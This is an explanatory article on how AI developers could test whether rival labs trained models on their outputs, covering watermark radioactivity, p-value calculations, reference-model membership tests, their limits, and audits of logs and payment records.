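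A student trained on watermarked text picks up some of the teacher's preference for marked tokens. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) called this effect "radioactivity" in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* and turned it into a test. The developer has the student write text and counts the marked tokens. Because the key is secret and random, a model that never learned from the teacher's text can favor those tokens only by luck. The p-value is the probability that such a model would produce at least as many marked tokens as the developer counted.

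Suppose the key marks half the vocabulary at each position, and 15 of the student's 20 tokens turn out to be marked, when chance would give about 10. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of marked and unmarked tokens, and 21,700 of them contain 15 or more marked ones. The p-value is

21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021.

An unrelated model would do this about once in 48 tries, so the result is suggestive but not enough for an accusation. A developer that tested 48 unrelated models would expect one of them to do it.

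Inherited marks are usually much fainter than this, so the tester needs more text. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a simple formula that errs on the side of caution:

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²),

where n is the number of tokens, g is the share of them that are marked, and γ is the share expected by chance. If 52 percent are marked instead of 50, 1,000 tokens give a p-value of 0.45, which is worthless. With 10,000 tokens it falls to 0.0003. The tokens have to be separate pieces of evidence, though. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) points out that a student may repeat a marked phrase just because it appears in the prompt, so testers must leave such repeats out.

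Published tests detect watermarks well when nobody tries to hide them. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student model with 7 billion parameters on about 14 million tokens of instructions and answers. When only 5 percent of this text came from a watermarked teacher model, the test gave a p-value below 0.00001. The test used the student's weights, which let the tester read the model's predictions directly instead of having it generate text.

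Stronger marks are easier to detect but make the teacher worse. Xu and colleagues designed a mark that favors the tokens a student is most likely to learn from. At the strength they used to measure detection rates, the teacher solved 67 percent of school mathematics problems, compared with around 80 percent when the mark was weaker. Few paying customers would accept that loss of accuracy. The developer could mark only the answers to suspicious requests, but then the student's training data would contain fewer marked answers, and the trace would be fainter.

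Rewriting the training data is a bigger problem for watermark detection. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 200,000 watermarked question-and-answer pairs. With one common watermarking scheme, a test on 10,000 tokens of the model's text gave a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻²⁸. The p-value was 0.002 when an ordinary paraphrasing program had reworded the training data first. More targeted methods removed the inherited watermark in every setting, and one did so without making the model less capable.

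Pan did this work as an intern at Zhipu, where a co-author also worked. The company therefore almost certainly knew that marks can be removed, though this isn't evidence that it has ever removed one.

A lab could also weaken the marks unintentionally by rewriting text to get cleaner training data, as Xiaomi and Zhipu allegedly did with conversations and reasoning traces. But Anthropic says they used Claude for the rewriting, and a marked version of Claude would have added new marks to the rewritten text.

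Some marks fade even without rewriting. Pan and colleagues couldn't detect the mark in a student model, even with a million tokens, when the marking rule depended on the three preceding tokens. Marks from different teachers can also interfere with one another, and the US agencies say that most of the labs they named drew on several American developers' models.

*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the developer has to put the marks in beforehand. Google has built a watermark called SynthID-Text into its Gemini chatbots, according to Pan and colleagues. The clues Anthropic has listed for its attributions come from accounts and requests, not from marks in the student models. If Claude's answers carried no mark in the spring of 2026, nobody can add one to the copies the labs already have.

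### Testing for particular answers

A membership test checks whether a model was trained on a particular text. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they were trained on, but also to text that is easy to predict. Xu and colleagues report that in surveys of language models' original training, most such tests did little better than chance.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get around this by comparing the model with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, they calculate

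score = average log p_later(token) − average log p_earlier(token)

over the tokens of that teacher's answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average for GPT's answers rises from −0.9 in the earlier version to −0.7 in the later one, and the average for Claude's rises from −1.3 to −0.8. The later version still finds GPT's answers easier to predict, but it has moved further toward Claude's, by 0.5 compared with 0.2. That makes Claude the likelier teacher.

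In a test on 19 small student models, each trained on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers, the method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. Using plain probability, without the earlier version, gave the right teacher for only two students, which is worse than guessing.

An auditor of Kimi or Qwen would have to decide whether any candidate was the teacher, which is much harder than picking the best of four. The table gives the results for this harder task and for the marks that Xu and colleagues tested. False detections are cases where the test identified a teacher that the student had not learned from.

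| Test | True teacher detected | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint, Xu and colleagues | 55 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Ordinary watermark, Xu and colleagues | 24 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Earlier version, with a threshold set on students of the same teachers, Rawat and colleagues | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Earlier version, with a threshold set on students of other teachers, Rawat and colleagues | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
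| Earlier version, on seven public models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, Rawat and colleagues | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The zeros don't rule out a sizable rate of false accusations, because a test that wrongly accuses 14 percent of models would still have about a 6 percent chance of making no mistakes in 19 tries. The fourth row is the most worrying for an audit, because a tester with no known students of Fable 5, for example, would have to set the threshold using students of other teachers.

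GLM-5.3 would be a good model to test against GLM-5.2, since Zhipu says the two have the same base and differ only in post-training. It is harder to choose an earlier model to compare with Qwen 3.6. If Anthropic is right that Qwen 3.5 was also trained on Claude's reasoning, comparing the two would hide part of the effect of that training.

An outsider would also lack the most useful text, Claude's full reasoning, which Anthropic doesn't show customers. When Rawat and colleagues hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, the method failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the models distilled from it. Only Anthropic, or somebody it trusts with Claude's reasoning, could therefore run the strongest version of the test.

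The method also assumes that a model had one teacher and that its training ended with supervised fine-tuning, whereas the accused labs probably used several teachers and then reinforcement learning. Rawat and colleagues don't know which model the method would identify if one model wrote the data and another rewrote it. Zhipu allegedly produced data this way when it had Claude clean up harvested reasoning.

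The results of their tests on well-known models can be hard to interpret. The method ranked OpenAI's o1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ near the top of the possible teachers of the original R1. R1 had also picked up o1's use of unusual Unicode characters. These findings support OpenAI's oldest complaint against DeepSeek better than anything in the US agencies' advisory. But the same method ranked R1 and QwQ highest among the possible teachers of OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b.

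OpenAI might have trained on Chinese models' outputs, but there are other possible explanations. All of these models may have been influenced by o1, whose full reasoning the researchers couldn't see. The choice of comparison model may also have affected the results, because the researchers had no suitable earlier version of gpt-oss and used GPT-2 XL, from 2019, instead. Rawat and colleagues call the results preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

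If a lab doesn't publish its model's weights, testers can only send the model questions and study its answers. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) proposes training one stand-in for the suspected teacher and another for the student, then comparing which internal parts of each become active on different tasks. The stand-ins learn only from the two models' outputs, so shared data or a third model could mislead this test too.

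Anthropic could also test directly whether a lab trained on the answers Claude sent to suspicious accounts. For each logged request, Anthropic would have the same Claude model write a second answer, keep it private, and check which of the two the lab's model predicts better. Both answers are in Claude's style, so a general resemblance to Claude wouldn't favor either. If the lab never trained on the delivered answers, its model should predict them better in about half the comparisons. If it did so in 65 of 100, the p-value would be about 0.002.

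This test would connect the accounts to the finished model, which neither the logs nor a comparison of writing style can do alone. It requires the student's weights and a record of what Claude sent, and Anthropic may have both for some of the labs. It could still miss answers that the lab had reworded. If the lab had kept only correct answers, Anthropic would have to discard wrong ones from its private set, or the delivered answers might score higher merely because they were better.

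### What a positive result would leave open

Even a perfect test would show only that a model was trained, directly or indirectly, on a teacher model's text. The lab might have collected the text through fraudulent accounts, bought it from a reseller, downloaded it as part of a public dataset, or got it from another lab's model. An inherited mark would look much the same in each case. Only the comparison with private answers would point to particular accounts, and it wouldn't show who opened them.

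The tests are also poor at measuring how much distillation took place. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, the test ranked the correct teacher first after a small student model had trained on only 32 answers. A small experiment by a lab could therefore produce a clear result, so such a result can't confirm a figure such as 151 million exchanges. It also can't show whether the company's leaders approved of the training or knew where the data came from.

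A negative result would prove even less, because a lab could have used Claude to grade answers or build practice environments without training on Claude's own answers.

### Opening the logs and other records

An outside auditor with access to Anthropic's logs could check the counts without publishing anything about customers. The auditor might draw 400 exchanges at random from the 151 million attributed to Alibaba and classify each one. If 40 were ordinary programming, the true share of ordinary programming in the full set would probably be between 7 and 13 percent. The auditor could also examine the accounts without seeing Anthropic's labels and check whether the evidence points to the same lab. Chinese officials, who have reportedly visited DeepSeek and Moonshot, may already be making similar checks of the labs' own records.

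Anthropic could let other companies check its indicators by publishing them as hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same code, but working out the data from the code is normally impractical. A cloud company could hash its own customers' email addresses and look for matches. The companies would have to add a shared secret to network addresses before hashing them, because there are only about 4.3 billion of the older kind and anyone could hash them all and compare the results.

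Publishing a hash of the whole evidence file would also let a judge confirm years later that nobody had altered it, though not that it was accurate to begin with. The developers already exchange indicators privately with one another, and Anthropic has published unhashed indicators in its case about fake dating apps.

Cloud and payment companies have evidence that Anthropic didn't produce. A card issuer may know who bought the virtual cards, and a cloud company may know who paid for the server that collected the answers. If those payments came from one of the labs, it would be hard to blame an unrelated reseller. Anthropic says industry partners corroborated some of its February findings, possibly using such records. But a bank is unlikely to hand over a customer's details without a legal order.

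A court could order a lab to produce its training records and internal messages, which would be the best evidence of what its staff intended. Enforcing the order would be difficult because Chinese law bars companies from giving foreign courts data stored in China without official approval. A lab with a subsidiary or assets abroad would have more reason to cooperate.

Desai and colleagues note that Elon Musk, the head of the American company xAI, testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Their detecting models also attributed most of the texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT. Without Musk's testimony, guessing or shared data could have explained that result.
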